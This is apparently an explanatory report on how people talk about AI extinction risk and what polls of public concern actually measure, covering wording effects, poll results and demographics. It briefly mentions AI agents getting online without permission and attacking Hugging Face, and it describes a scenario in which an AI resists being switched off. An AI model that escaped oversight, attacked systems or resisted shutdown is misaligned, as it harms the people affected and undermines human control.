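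A commenter asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, given that AI companies and investors had lobbied against it. Soares answered that, as far as he remembered, he had expected a more explicit bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. That trade-off leaves a legislator with a hard choice, since even a weak law might have reduced the danger somewhat.

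ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, has given blunt warnings on a larger scale. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti says the group briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year, "without mincing words", and persuaded over 110 British lawmakers to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* adds that 11 MPs from three parties later sponsored an amendment that would create binding powers against catastrophic AI risk. The House of Commons had not yet considered it when the assessment appeared. Plain talk of extinction did not stop politicians from several parties from signing up, but nobody gave a matched group of lawmakers a softer briefing, so we can't tell whether bluntness worked better.

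### Saying only what one believes

Several people who commented on Soares's essay shared his worry but not his confidence. One agreed that speakers shouldn't sound ashamed, but did not believe that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence. This commenter suggested that people work out what they do believe, such as that the threat is real and society should do more about it, and say so without embarrassment. Soares agreed, as he had never wanted people to pretend to be more certain than they were.

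The two sides still differ about what someone in the middle should say. Soares thinks people get caught up in arguing whether the risk is 25% or more than 90%, and then sound hesitant to officials, even though people at either figure would agree that the race to build superintelligence is reckless. One commenter who takes the 25% view would not simply say "this should stop". They compared saying so to the position of leftists in Iran who said the Shah's regime should end, and were right in a sense, but had no control over what replaced it. The commenter thinks a badly designed halt to AI could also make things worse, so the qualification is part of what they believe.

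Another commenter warned against treating a claim as obvious when it isn't obvious to the listener. The listener may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and may not feel free to object. It is easier to persuade someone that AI is a huge deal than to persuade them that it might want to take our possessions, so this commenter tries to signal which claims are more contentious. Speakers can follow this advice and still be blunt, and it would probably prevent much of the ridicule they fear.

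### Is the movement too strange or too closed?

Researchers were already divided in the early years of public debate over whether sensational claims helped or hurt their cause. FAR AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, that covered the mistakes their community had made. Four said that some voices put people off with extreme or weird views, citing Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster and the protests of PauseAI, a campaign group. But David Krueger, an AI researcher, thought the community was too scared of sensational language such as "AI might take over", which he considered a clear way to communicate the concern.

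Eight of the 17 participants thought the community was too insular. Two of these said it had been too quick to dismiss researchers who study present harms such as racism in AI systems, and two others complained about jargon such as "p(doom)", which can make the community sound like a cult. Several participants criticised people at MIRI, who had little chance to respond because the interviewer could not find anyone there who was available. The counts are minimums because not every topic came up in every interview.

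Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that the AI safety field's insularity was partly deliberate. For years, people in the field preferred long technical posts and private meetings with policymakers, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. To illustrate the result, the article describes a protest in San Francisco in March 2026, where between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, carried signs such as "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". Few passers-by would have understood the slogan, which refers to the chips that run AI models.

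The magazine Transformer proposes that people worried about extinction form a coalition with people who worry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. John Sherman, who campaigns on extinction risk, told the magazine that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". The writer Anton Leicht objects that a popular movement would end up dropping its central concern, extinction, and could damage the credibility that makes politicians listen to experts. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that organised groups will shape the result.

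A former PauseAI organiser who commented on Soares's essay had spent about a year trying to recruit people through other issues. The organiser expected them to become concerned about extinction later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The group shared its material with a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI art and got no response. The organiser now thinks extinction should be at the front of everything the group does. This suggests that a movement can't count on support from people who are angry about a related issue, but it is only one campaign's experience, and a group opposed to data centres might respond differently.

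Speaking plainly about extinction risks encouraging violence as well as inviting ridicule. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk. PauseAI condemned the attack. Sherman had earlier lost a job at the Center for AI Safety after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words. Transformer points out that decades of grave warnings about the climate did not produce comparable violence against oil executives, and argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do. Speakers can say how bad they think the danger is without suggesting that violence would reduce it.

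### What critics say about speculative AI

The strongest objections to speculative claims about AI come from people who think the speakers should be more embarrassed to make them. Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, reviews speculation about superintelligence in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) and finds it full of vague terms, unfounded assertions and manipulative claims. Grba writes that one can usually replace "superintelligence" in these stories with "magic" or "deity" without changing their meaning. Researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence, so they can't say how close a machine is to exceeding ours. They also have no past cases to check their predictions against.

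Warnings about AI risk are often vague, and fear of ridicule probably makes them vaguer. Soares complains that his own allies talk of "extreme risks" so that the danger can be "tiny on Monday and large on Tuesday". The best reply to the charge of vagueness is to make claims that observers can check. For example, the prediction that AI agents would hack an outside company could be checked without defining intelligence. The lack of past cases is a good reason to distrust anyone's exact probability of extinction, and an equally good reason to distrust confident predictions that nothing will go wrong.

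Grba also criticises the use of expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If the future could contain a billion billion people, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving it is worth a million lives by this calculation. Both inputs are guesses, and a large enough guess about the future can justify almost any expense. This is a good objection to such arguments. However, someone who puts the risk at 10% doesn't need to count future generations, since a tenth of the roughly eight billion people alive today is 800 million. The dispute is then about whether 10% is a reasonable estimate.

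Grba's third target is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* introduced many readers to AI risk in 2014. Grba sees no reason why software built for a fixed goal would decide that its ultimate purpose was domination. Few people who warn about AI risk claim that it would, since they expect an AI to seek power only as a means to some other goal. Grba's criticism of proposed remedies is stronger. Bostrom has discussed a system in which everyone would wear cameras and microphones monitored by AI, and a government could abuse this even if the danger it was meant to prevent never existed. Grba wants people outside the technology elite to scrutinise such ideas sceptically, while keeping an open mind about possible breakthroughs.

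Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, divide the debate into "doomsayers", who fear extinction, "reformers", who fight present harms, and "warriors", who talk about national security. They side mostly with the reformers. In their view the doomsayers worry about a far-off future, and some hold a philosophy that would sacrifice people alive today to prevent an imagined disaster. Schneier and Sanders quote the historian David C. Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with those of the present. They also fear that the doomsayers' warnings will distract from more immediate concerns.

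The first reader to comment on the essay answered most of this. Many forecasters by then expected human-level AI within ten years, so a person could worry about AI within their own lifetime without holding any special view about the far future. People already make the same kind of sacrifice today to limit climate change. The reader also objected to the essay's use of Elon Musk's opinions about who should have children, which have nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. Schneier and Sanders concede that society can deal with more than one problem at a time.

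They also cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose argument is harder to answer. He expects us to see the existential dangers coming and to have time to change course. Events in the summer of 2026 gave this some support, since the public learned of AI agents attacking a company long before any AI could threaten humanity. But those agents had been getting online without permission since May and still managed to attack Hugging Face in July, so early warnings help only if the people who receive them act in time.

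### Reporting a claim that is uncertain and grave

Journalists can mislead readers by treating a speculative warning about AI as settled or silly, or by balancing opposing views badly. False balance usually means giving a fringe view the same weight as a consensus. There is no consensus on AI risk, but an interview that pairs Roman Yampolskiy, who is nearly certain of doom, with Yann LeCun, who finds it very unlikely, still misleads readers by leaving out less extreme views. Some experts in Field's survey thought both that researchers should be concerned and that people overstate the danger, and a fair report would include someone with that view.

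Axios observed that people outside the AI companies increasingly hear the warnings as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment about probability. If a report gives a 10% chance of extinction without comment, readers may assume that someone measured it, but omitting the number hides how worried the speaker is. A journalist could convey the alarm accurately in one sentence by giving Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years and adding that it is a personal judgement and that other researchers give much lower figures.

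Separating events from predictions also helps. A reporter can state as fact that the attack on Hugging Face happened. The claim that a more capable system will one day escape for good is a prediction, and the reporter can ask what it depends on. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people would get a second chance after a serious mistake. A reader who knows this can judge which of them the next piece of AI news supports, which is more useful than hearing that one of them sounds like science fiction.

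## What poll answers about human extinction measure

Between October 2025 and September 2026, pollsters asked Americans several times whether AI could end humanity, and the headline figures ranged from 27% to 73%. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the lowest figure, from a poll for the online magazine The Argument. The highest comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov (2025) ran a survey for Yahoo, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports one by Public First for Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers harm to people, a less severe outcome.

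| Poll | Date | Who answered | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% likely |
| The Argument, from Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, from The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
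| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Americans | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

### Concern, likelihood and possibility

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. That was the median estimate in an American survey by Rethink Priorities, although the most common answer was about 1%. She would tell The Argument's pollsters that extinction is not likely. She might tell Politico's that the risk is moderate or even significant, because a 15% chance of everyone dying is hard to call small, and she could truthfully tell Quinnipiac's that she is very concerned. The same belief would then count toward the headline figures from Politico and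 Quinnipiac but not the one from The Argument.

People can be somewhat concerned about something they consider possible but unlikely, and Quinnipiac asked only whether AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. Its 73% consists of 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Politico's 63% also includes weaker answers. It combines 17% who called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Counting only the stronger answers gives 38% and 37% for these two September polls, which is much closer to The Argument's 27%.

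Headline writers tend to drop these gradations. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) counted everyone who saw at least a moderate risk as fearing the end of humanity. Landymore's (2026) headline about the same poll, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, is even stronger, though the article gives the milder wording and adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

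The gap between YouGov's 53% and The Argument's 27% is harder to explain, since both polls asked about likelihood. Growing alarm can't be the reason, because the later poll gave the lower figure. Some people may think AI could "destroy humanity" by ruining civilisation or human relationships while leaving people alive, whereas extinction means that nobody survives. The Argument also questioned only registered voters, and YouGov's respondents had just answered a long series of questions about AI.

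Two polls from April 2023 show how much answers depend on the question. YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to end the human race, with no time limit, and 44% said at least somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities estimated that 22% of American adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten years. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Differences in recruitment and answer options could account for some of the gap between the two polls. Even so, the figures ranged from 4% to 44%, nearly as wide a spread as between The Argument and Quinnipiac.

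### How much the date matters

Comparing concern between dates fairly requires asking the same question each time. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026 among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. The rise across the whole public was therefore probably smaller than 19 points, which is a real change but much smaller than the differences that wording can produce.

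General expectations of AI changed even less over the summer when AI agents hacked Hugging Face. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 53% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March.

Polls taken at different times may also use different wording. In March 2026, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reported that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Six months later, Quinnipiac reported that 73% were concerned about AI potentially threatening the human race's survival. Events in between may have raised the number, but YouGov did not name AI, and it asked about a more definite outcome. The gap between the two figures therefore mostly reflects the difference between the questions and is not a reliable measure of a trend.

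### Ambiguous questions

Rethink Priorities points out that poll respondents who say they are "concerned" about extinction may be saying how probable they think it is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. To measure anxiety separately, it asked how much people worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI. It estimated that in 2023, 72% of American adults worried little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Most people therefore did not feel dread, even though nearly half the public said they were concerned about extinction.

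"AI" is ambiguous too. Early in 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans about "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% expected them to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities asked about AI without that description and estimated that 48% did. It also offered more answer options, so the description may not be the only cause of the gap, but a phrase that brings a hostile robot to mind could easily make people more pessimistic.

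Quinnipiac's question also did not specify how AI would threaten human survival. When the pollsters asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Much of the 73% could be people who fear terrorists or governments with powerful AI, so the figure does not measure how many people accept the argument that AI systems will escape human control.

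A question can also contain a condition that readers of the headline overlook. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone confident that companies will build good safeguards can agree and still expect everything to go well.

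### Agreement and answers made up on the spot

Some respondents agree with almost any statement a pollster puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Business Insider describes a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans agreed that AI poses an existential threat to humanity, nearly three times as many as disagreed. Some of the 61% may have agreed because it was the easier answer. Later in the same article, Business Insider describes the belief as being about "risks to civilization", a much milder claim that almost anyone could accept.

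Pollsters can reduce this problem by presenting both sides of an argument. YouGov tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development, giving each to a random third of its respondents. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question mentioned only the fears of technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60% when it also included their critics' reply. One-sided wording made little difference, perhaps because people could answer from a general wish for caution. It may have more influence on forecasts of extinction than on this policy question.

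A non-attitude is an answer that someone makes up on the spot because they had no opinion before the pollster asked. Rethink Priorities calls these "pseudo-opinions" and warns that questions about AI risk are likely to produce them, because the subject is complicated and was new to most people in 2023. Non-attitudes can't be identified from the answer alone, but Quinnipiac's results hint at them. About 2% of respondents gave no opinion on whether they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, while 13% gave none on whether AI would do more good or harm in their own daily lives. People are unlikely to have thought more about human survival than about their own lives, so some of the answers about survival may have been non-attitudes. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 40% of Americans said they understood the issues around AI not very much or not at all.

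People can know that something worries them without having studied it. Even a non-attitude, an answer invented in a few seconds, shows how a person reacts when the subject first comes up. But different wording or a different preceding question can change such an answer, so it would be a mistake to predict the person's vote from it.

Other people have a real opinion but hide it, as experts who fear ridicule do. Rethink Priorities looked for this by asking Americans what share of the population thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. People who won't admit to an embarrassing belief may still report honestly that others hold it. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% expressed the belief themselves. Some respondents may have played down their own fears, or people may just be bad at guessing what strangers think.

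### The effect of earlier questions

An earlier question can change how people answer a later one. In its first poll of April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults about AI overtaking human intelligence and then about a pause, in a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Critics complained that the earlier questions had frightened people, so YouGov polled another 1,000 Americans later that month. It moved the question about the pause to the end, dropped the one about intelligence, and let people answer that it was impossible for AI to end humanity.

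The result was the same, with 46% at least somewhat concerned in both polls. This is good but not conclusive evidence against the complaint, because YouGov changed several things at once. Removing the frightening questions could have lowered concern about AI, while adding questions about other ways humanity could end raised it by a similar amount.

The Yahoo poll of October 2025 had many more questions leading up to the one about extinction. YouGov asked 19 questions about AI, some only of chatbot users, before asking about the destruction of humanity. They covered whether AI content had fooled people, whether chatbots were addictive or made people dumber, and whether respondents could imagine a sexual relationship with one. By then many people were probably thinking about AI negatively. This may have raised the 53% figure, but nobody can say by how much without a second group that skipped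 those questions.

### AI, aliens and acts of God

YouGov's second poll of April 2023 asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, and the results are a reason not to take any one figure literally. The table shows the share of Americans who thought each cause at least somewhat likely to end humanity, and the share who were at least somewhat concerned about it.

| Cause | Likely | Concerned |
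|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| An act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| A global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

A quarter of Americans said that an alien invasion was likely to wipe us out. Some of them probably meant it, but others may have been joking, clicking quickly or giving the same answer to every item. A sceptic could assume that any frightening idea would get at least 25%, and subtract that from the 44% for AI to leave 19%.

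This subtraction does establish a minimum. If everyone who called an alien invasion likely said the same of AI, then 19% of Americans called AI likely but not aliens. If the two groups did not overlap, that share would be 44%. The true figure is between the two, and finding it would require each person's answers to both questions.

We can't conclude that only 19% really believed AI was likely to end humanity. The calculation excludes everyone who said yes to aliens, including people who had thought carefully about AI. It also depends on careless answers only raising the total, but people who reject every item without thinking lower it. If we used the act of God as the floor instead, AI's support would be minus 18%. The act of God is a bad floor because many religious people sincerely expect one, but we have no way of knowing which item attracts only insincere answers. 80,000 Hours' *The public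 is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* notes that respondents could also have taken "act of God" literally or figuratively.

A better check is to count the people who say yes to everything. YouGov reports that 10% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes. Subtracting them from the 46% who were concerned about AI leaves 36% who were concerned about AI but not about every other cause. Most people who expressed concern about AI therefore made some distinction between threats.

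The answers about an act of God also show why polls need to ask about likelihood and concern separately. Far more people thought extinction by an act of God was likely than were concerned about it, perhaps because believers can expect the end of the world and welcome it. For AI, the two figures were almost equal.

Before the same poll mentioned any causes, 43% of respondents were concerned about the human race ending, but 66% were later concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone worried about nuclear weapons ending the human race should also be worried about it ending at all. YouGov attributes the inconsistency to the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story seems more probable than a general one that contains it. Naming AI may raise concern in the same way, which is another reason to be careful with the 41% who feared "a technology" in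 March 2026.

Far fewer people pick aliens when a poll limits their choices. In August 2025 YouGov asked Americans to pick up to three causes that were most likely to end humanity. Sixteen percent picked AI, 3% a zombie apocalypse and 2% an alien invasion. People with limited choices don't use one on something they only half believe, so this format removes many careless answers. But it also leaves out people who think AI is likely to end humanity but consider nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic more likely to do so.

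### When nobody mentions AI first

All the questions discussed so far mentioned AI. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities instead asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, had earlier asked a similar question and found that about 7% of respondents named AI in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

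In 2023, YouGov let Britons choose up to three causes of human extinction from a list, and about 17% picked AI. We might expect every figure to be higher in the open-ended survey, because nearly everyone in it wrote three answers, while YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two. The figures were higher for climate change (58%, compared with 38%) and pandemics (37%, compared with 29%). Fewer people named nuclear weapons, but many wrote "war", and 75% mentioned nuclear weapons or war. The figure for AI was lower by almost half, without a similar explanation.

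Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons. It may not occur to many people that AI could cause extinction, though they find it plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until seeing it on a list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. We can't tell from the survey which reason matters more. The fear of looking silly seems weaker in an anonymous online form than in front of a senator, and some respondents did write about God or aliens, so I expect more people left AI out because they didn't think of it than because they were embarrassed.

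An open-ended question can still miss people who think AI extinction is fairly likely, because they may name three other causes that came to mind sooner. It also doesn't measure how likely people think their answers are, since someone who considers extinction almost impossible can still list three ways it might happen. The 9% is best read as the share of Britons in 2024 for whom AI was among the first causes of human extinction that came to mind.

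### Belief and priority

Most people who say AI is likely to kill everyone don't treat it as a more urgent problem than the price of petrol, though we might expect them to if they really believed it. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

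If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without putting AI in their top two issues, only about 2% thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else (about 4 points of the remaining 73). People who thought AI would probably end humanity were therefore hardly more likely to make it a priority than people who did not. The published percentages are rounded, so the real difference could be somewhat larger, but about nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely still ranked two other issues above AI.

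The simplest explanation is that the belief is shallow. A voter who has never considered the question says "likely" because it sounds reasonable, then goes back to everyday concerns. The evidence about non-attitudes supports this, as does the drop from 17% to 9% when Britons had to think of AI themselves.

People could also give the same answers sincerely if they think extinction is decades away. In Rethink Priorities' poll, more than half of those who thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 50 years did not think it was that likely within ten. Someone who expects extinction in 2070 can reasonably vote on healthcare in 2026. Jain favours a version of this explanation, in which the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Voters polled by The Argument opposed bans on automation in most industries but supported them in software engineering and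 manufacturing, where AI has already had the most impact.

People may also feel helpless. Rethink Priorities found that everyday worry about AI was more closely tied to expecting general harm than to expecting extinction, and suggested that people dwell more on problems such as job loss because they can do something about them. A person who sees no way to stop superintelligence has little reason to vote on the issue. But polls suggest that many Americans think something can be done. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and in Politico's, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue it. Supporting a policy in a survey takes little effort, so these answers weaken the case for helplessness but don't rule it out.

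Finally, the format limits people to two issues. A voter who ranks AI third, behind the economy and healthcare, looks the same in the results as one who never thinks about it, though the "don't care" in Jain's headline describes only the second. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked voters that June to name the most important political issue in their own words. The results listed climate separately, at 1%, but not AI. That question allowed only one answer, which made AI even less likely to appear.

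The two-issue limit cannot be the whole explanation. It should make everyone less likely to choose AI, but people who think extinction is likely should still choose it much more often than those who don't, and they chose it only slightly more often. The 2023 question about daily worry had no such limit, and few people said they worried a lot. Shallow belief and distance fit these results better, and they probably apply to different people. Pollsters could tell these explanations apart by asking those who call extinction likely when they expect it, whether anyone could prevent it, and whether they had thought about it before the poll.

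If people sincerely expect a distant danger, an event that brings it closer could make it a priority almost overnight, whereas people with no settled view could move in either direction. Jain compares AI with abortion in the United States, where polls taken before the end of Roe v. Wade gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans. The Argument's poll ended in early June 2026, about seven weeks before the public learned that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, so its 6% describes voters who had not yet had a shock like that.

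## Who is worried and the reasons they give

In June 2026, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. These results come from a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 people, reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). The question measures general worry about AI, so a teacher who is tired of marking essays written by chatbots counts as concerned even if she has never thought about extinction.

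General worry about AI and worry about extinction have not risen and fallen together. Almost all of the increase in Pew's figure came between 2022 and 2023, when it rose from 38% to 52%. OpenAI had released ChatGPT shortly before the 2022 survey, and it became widely known over the following months. Pew's figure has since stayed between 50% and 52%, but worry about extinction fell for part of that time. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. By the end of 2024, only 36% did. YouGov (2025) then recorded 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. Many people evidently stopped worrying about extinction for a while but remained just as uneasy about AI in their daily lives.

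### Jobs, relationships and purpose

Much of the general worry about AI is about jobs. McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expect it to create more. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%.

Far more people expect AI to cause job losses than fear for their own job. In August 2025, 62% of Americans told YouGov that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, but only 22% of workers were very or fairly worried about their current job. Americans were also more likely to expect harm to society than to themselves. In February 2026, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves, according to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026). People who see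 AI as mainly a problem for others have less reason to make it their top political issue.

Americans also worry about what AI will do to people's characters and relationships. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University survey in which 69% of adults said AI would weaken the bonds between people, and at least a third of them said it would do so "a lot". When asked to choose between two statements, 64% agreed that AI would undermine our sense of purpose by replacing us in most tasks, and 36% that it would help us find greater purpose by freeing us from routine ones. The question had no middle option, so the 64% must include some people who leaned only slightly that way. Among users, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers.

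### Sixteen worries compared

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a study that measured worry about superintelligence alongside many of these everyday fears. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, ran it in October 2025 with 403 Americans recruited online through Positly. The researchers listed 16 common complaints about AI that they found on the internet. Participants saw them one at a time in random order and rated their concern about each from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The table ranks the concerns by average rating.

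| Rank | Concern | Rank | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | 9 | AI plagiarising people's work |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation of individuals | 10 | Bias and discrimination |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | 11 | Inequality |
| 4 | Loss of jobs | 12 | People secretly using AI |
| 5 | Concentration of power | 13 | Superintelligence |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | 14 | Low-quality AI content |
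| 7 | Handing more and more control to AI | 15 | Relationships with AI |
| 8 | Ideological bias in AI | 16 | AI itself suffering |

Superintelligence ranked thirteenth, behind students passing off AI essays as their own. The ranking understates how much it worried people, because every concern except the suffering of AI averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). The averages in the middle of the list were also so close that their order could easily change in another sample. The order is more reliable at the two ends, where the top three were clearly ahead of everything from fifth place down and AI suffering was clearly last.

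The top three all involve people using AI against other people, and participants could have read news reports of each. Superintelligence and AI suffering are the most speculative items on the list. Travis M. suggests that people may care less about AI suffering because no prominent figures are telling them to take it seriously. Another possibility is that they think a machine's suffering would not matter even if it were real.

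People who worried about one item tended to worry about the others. The correlation between pairs of concerns averaged 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. This factor could be a general unease about AI. It could also partly reflect how people use rating scales, since some choose "extremely" for anything they dislike and others rarely choose it. Someone's answer about superintelligence probably depends a good deal on their feelings about AI as a whole.

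The study also confirmed that people worry more about society than about themselves. Before seeing the list, 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% of participants were more worried for themselves than for society, while 43% were more worried for society.

About half of the participants read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the others also read a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the longer text explained why a system told to make as much money as possible would try to stop anyone from switching it off, and warned that this could end all life on Earth. Across the 16 concerns, the longer descriptions raised the average rating by 0.14 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Travis M. concludes that people's lack of worry is not due to a lack of information. That may be right,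 but about three quarters of participants already claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI, so the descriptions may have told them little that was new.

### What demographics explain

To find out who worries most, the researchers averaged each participant's 16 ratings and tried to predict this score from 12 characteristics: age, gender, education, knowledge of AI, three measures of political outlook, social class, income, how urban the person's area was, religiosity and spirituality. Together, these explained 8% of the variance in scores.

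Variance measures how much people's scores differ. Without knowing anything about the participants, the best guess for each person's score is the group's average, and the variance is the average squared error of those guesses. A regression uses the 12 characteristics, including age, income and politics, to make a separate guess for each person. In this study, the separate guesses made the average squared error 8% smaller. Because the errors are squared, the typical error shrank by only about 4%. If guessing the average was typically off by one point, the regression's guesses would still be off by about 0.96 points.

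Even 8% may be an overestimate. With 403 participants, 12 random predictors would explain about 3% of the variance by chance. Unless the 8% was already adjusted for this, the real share is probably closer to 5%.

Only two characteristics made a noticeable difference, and both effects were small. Women were somewhat more concerned than men, and spiritual people somewhat more than others. Spirituality was also the only characteristic notably correlated with concern about superintelligence in particular (0.20). Travis M. speculates that spiritual people may be more drawn to moral and existential questions, but the study did not test this.

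Despite the low figure, the American participants' scores for worry about AI differed a lot, and careless slips would mostly cancel out because each score averages 16 answers. The difference between worried and calm people must come mainly from something the researchers did not ask about, such as personality, trust in companies or the news a person follows. Judging by the study by Stein and colleagues, personality would probably help explain the difference only a little.

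Groups with similar average scores across the 16 concerns can also worry about different things. Conservatives were less concerned than progressives about inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and bias (−0.16), but politics made no notable difference to the other 14 concerns or to the overall score. In October 2025, Travis M. took this as a sign that nobody had yet politicised AI. By September 2026, liberals were much more worried than conservatives about extinction.

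### Age

In 2023 polling, older Americans were more likely than younger ones to be concerned about AI in daily life, but younger Americans were twice as likely to be concerned that it would end humanity.

| Question | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life, Pew, 2021 | 31% | 43% |
| The same, 2023 | 42% | 61% |
| The same, 2026 | 55% | 59% |
| Concerned about AI ending the human race, YouGov, April 2023 | 60% | 30% |
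| Chose AI as one of three likeliest causes of extinction, YouGov, August 2025 | 21% | 11% |

General worry has since evened out across age groups. Young adults kept growing more concerned after 2023, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%, the lowest of any age group in the 2026 survey. The share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11%. Growing fear for jobs among young people, who are just starting their careers, probably explains some of this change.

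Young people worry more than older people about AI causing extinction, but many seem to expect disaster from several causes. In the April 2023 poll, YouGov found age gaps of about the same size for climate change, asteroids, alien invasion and acts of God, though none for nuclear weapons or world war. Thirty percent of under-30s thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 13% of people aged 65 and over.

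Careless answers may widen the age gap. In August 2025, 6% of under-30s and almost nobody over 65 chose a zombie apocalypse as one of the most likely causes of human extinction. Some of those young respondents were surely joking or clicking at random. But twice as many under-30s as over-65s still chose AI in a poll that limited them to three causes, and too few people chose zombies to explain a ten-point gap.

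The Clearer Thinking study found no notable link between age and concern about superintelligence. It reported only correlations stronger than 0.15, so a weaker link with age could have gone unreported. Its question also concerned AI that might gain the power to shape civilisation, "potentially in ways harmful to humanity", which is much vaguer than human extinction.

### Sex

Women are more worried than men about AI in general. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. When asked about AI's effect on them personally, 33% of women expected it to be negative and 17% positive, while men were evenly divided. The survey also found that 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly.

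Pew found that 47% of women and 50% of men had used a chatbot, so women's worry does not come simply from avoiding the technology. Two years earlier, the gap was 11 points. Men were more likely to use a chatbot every day and to have heard a lot about AI. They were also more likely to say that chatbots helped their productivity, so they may be getting more out of the same tools.

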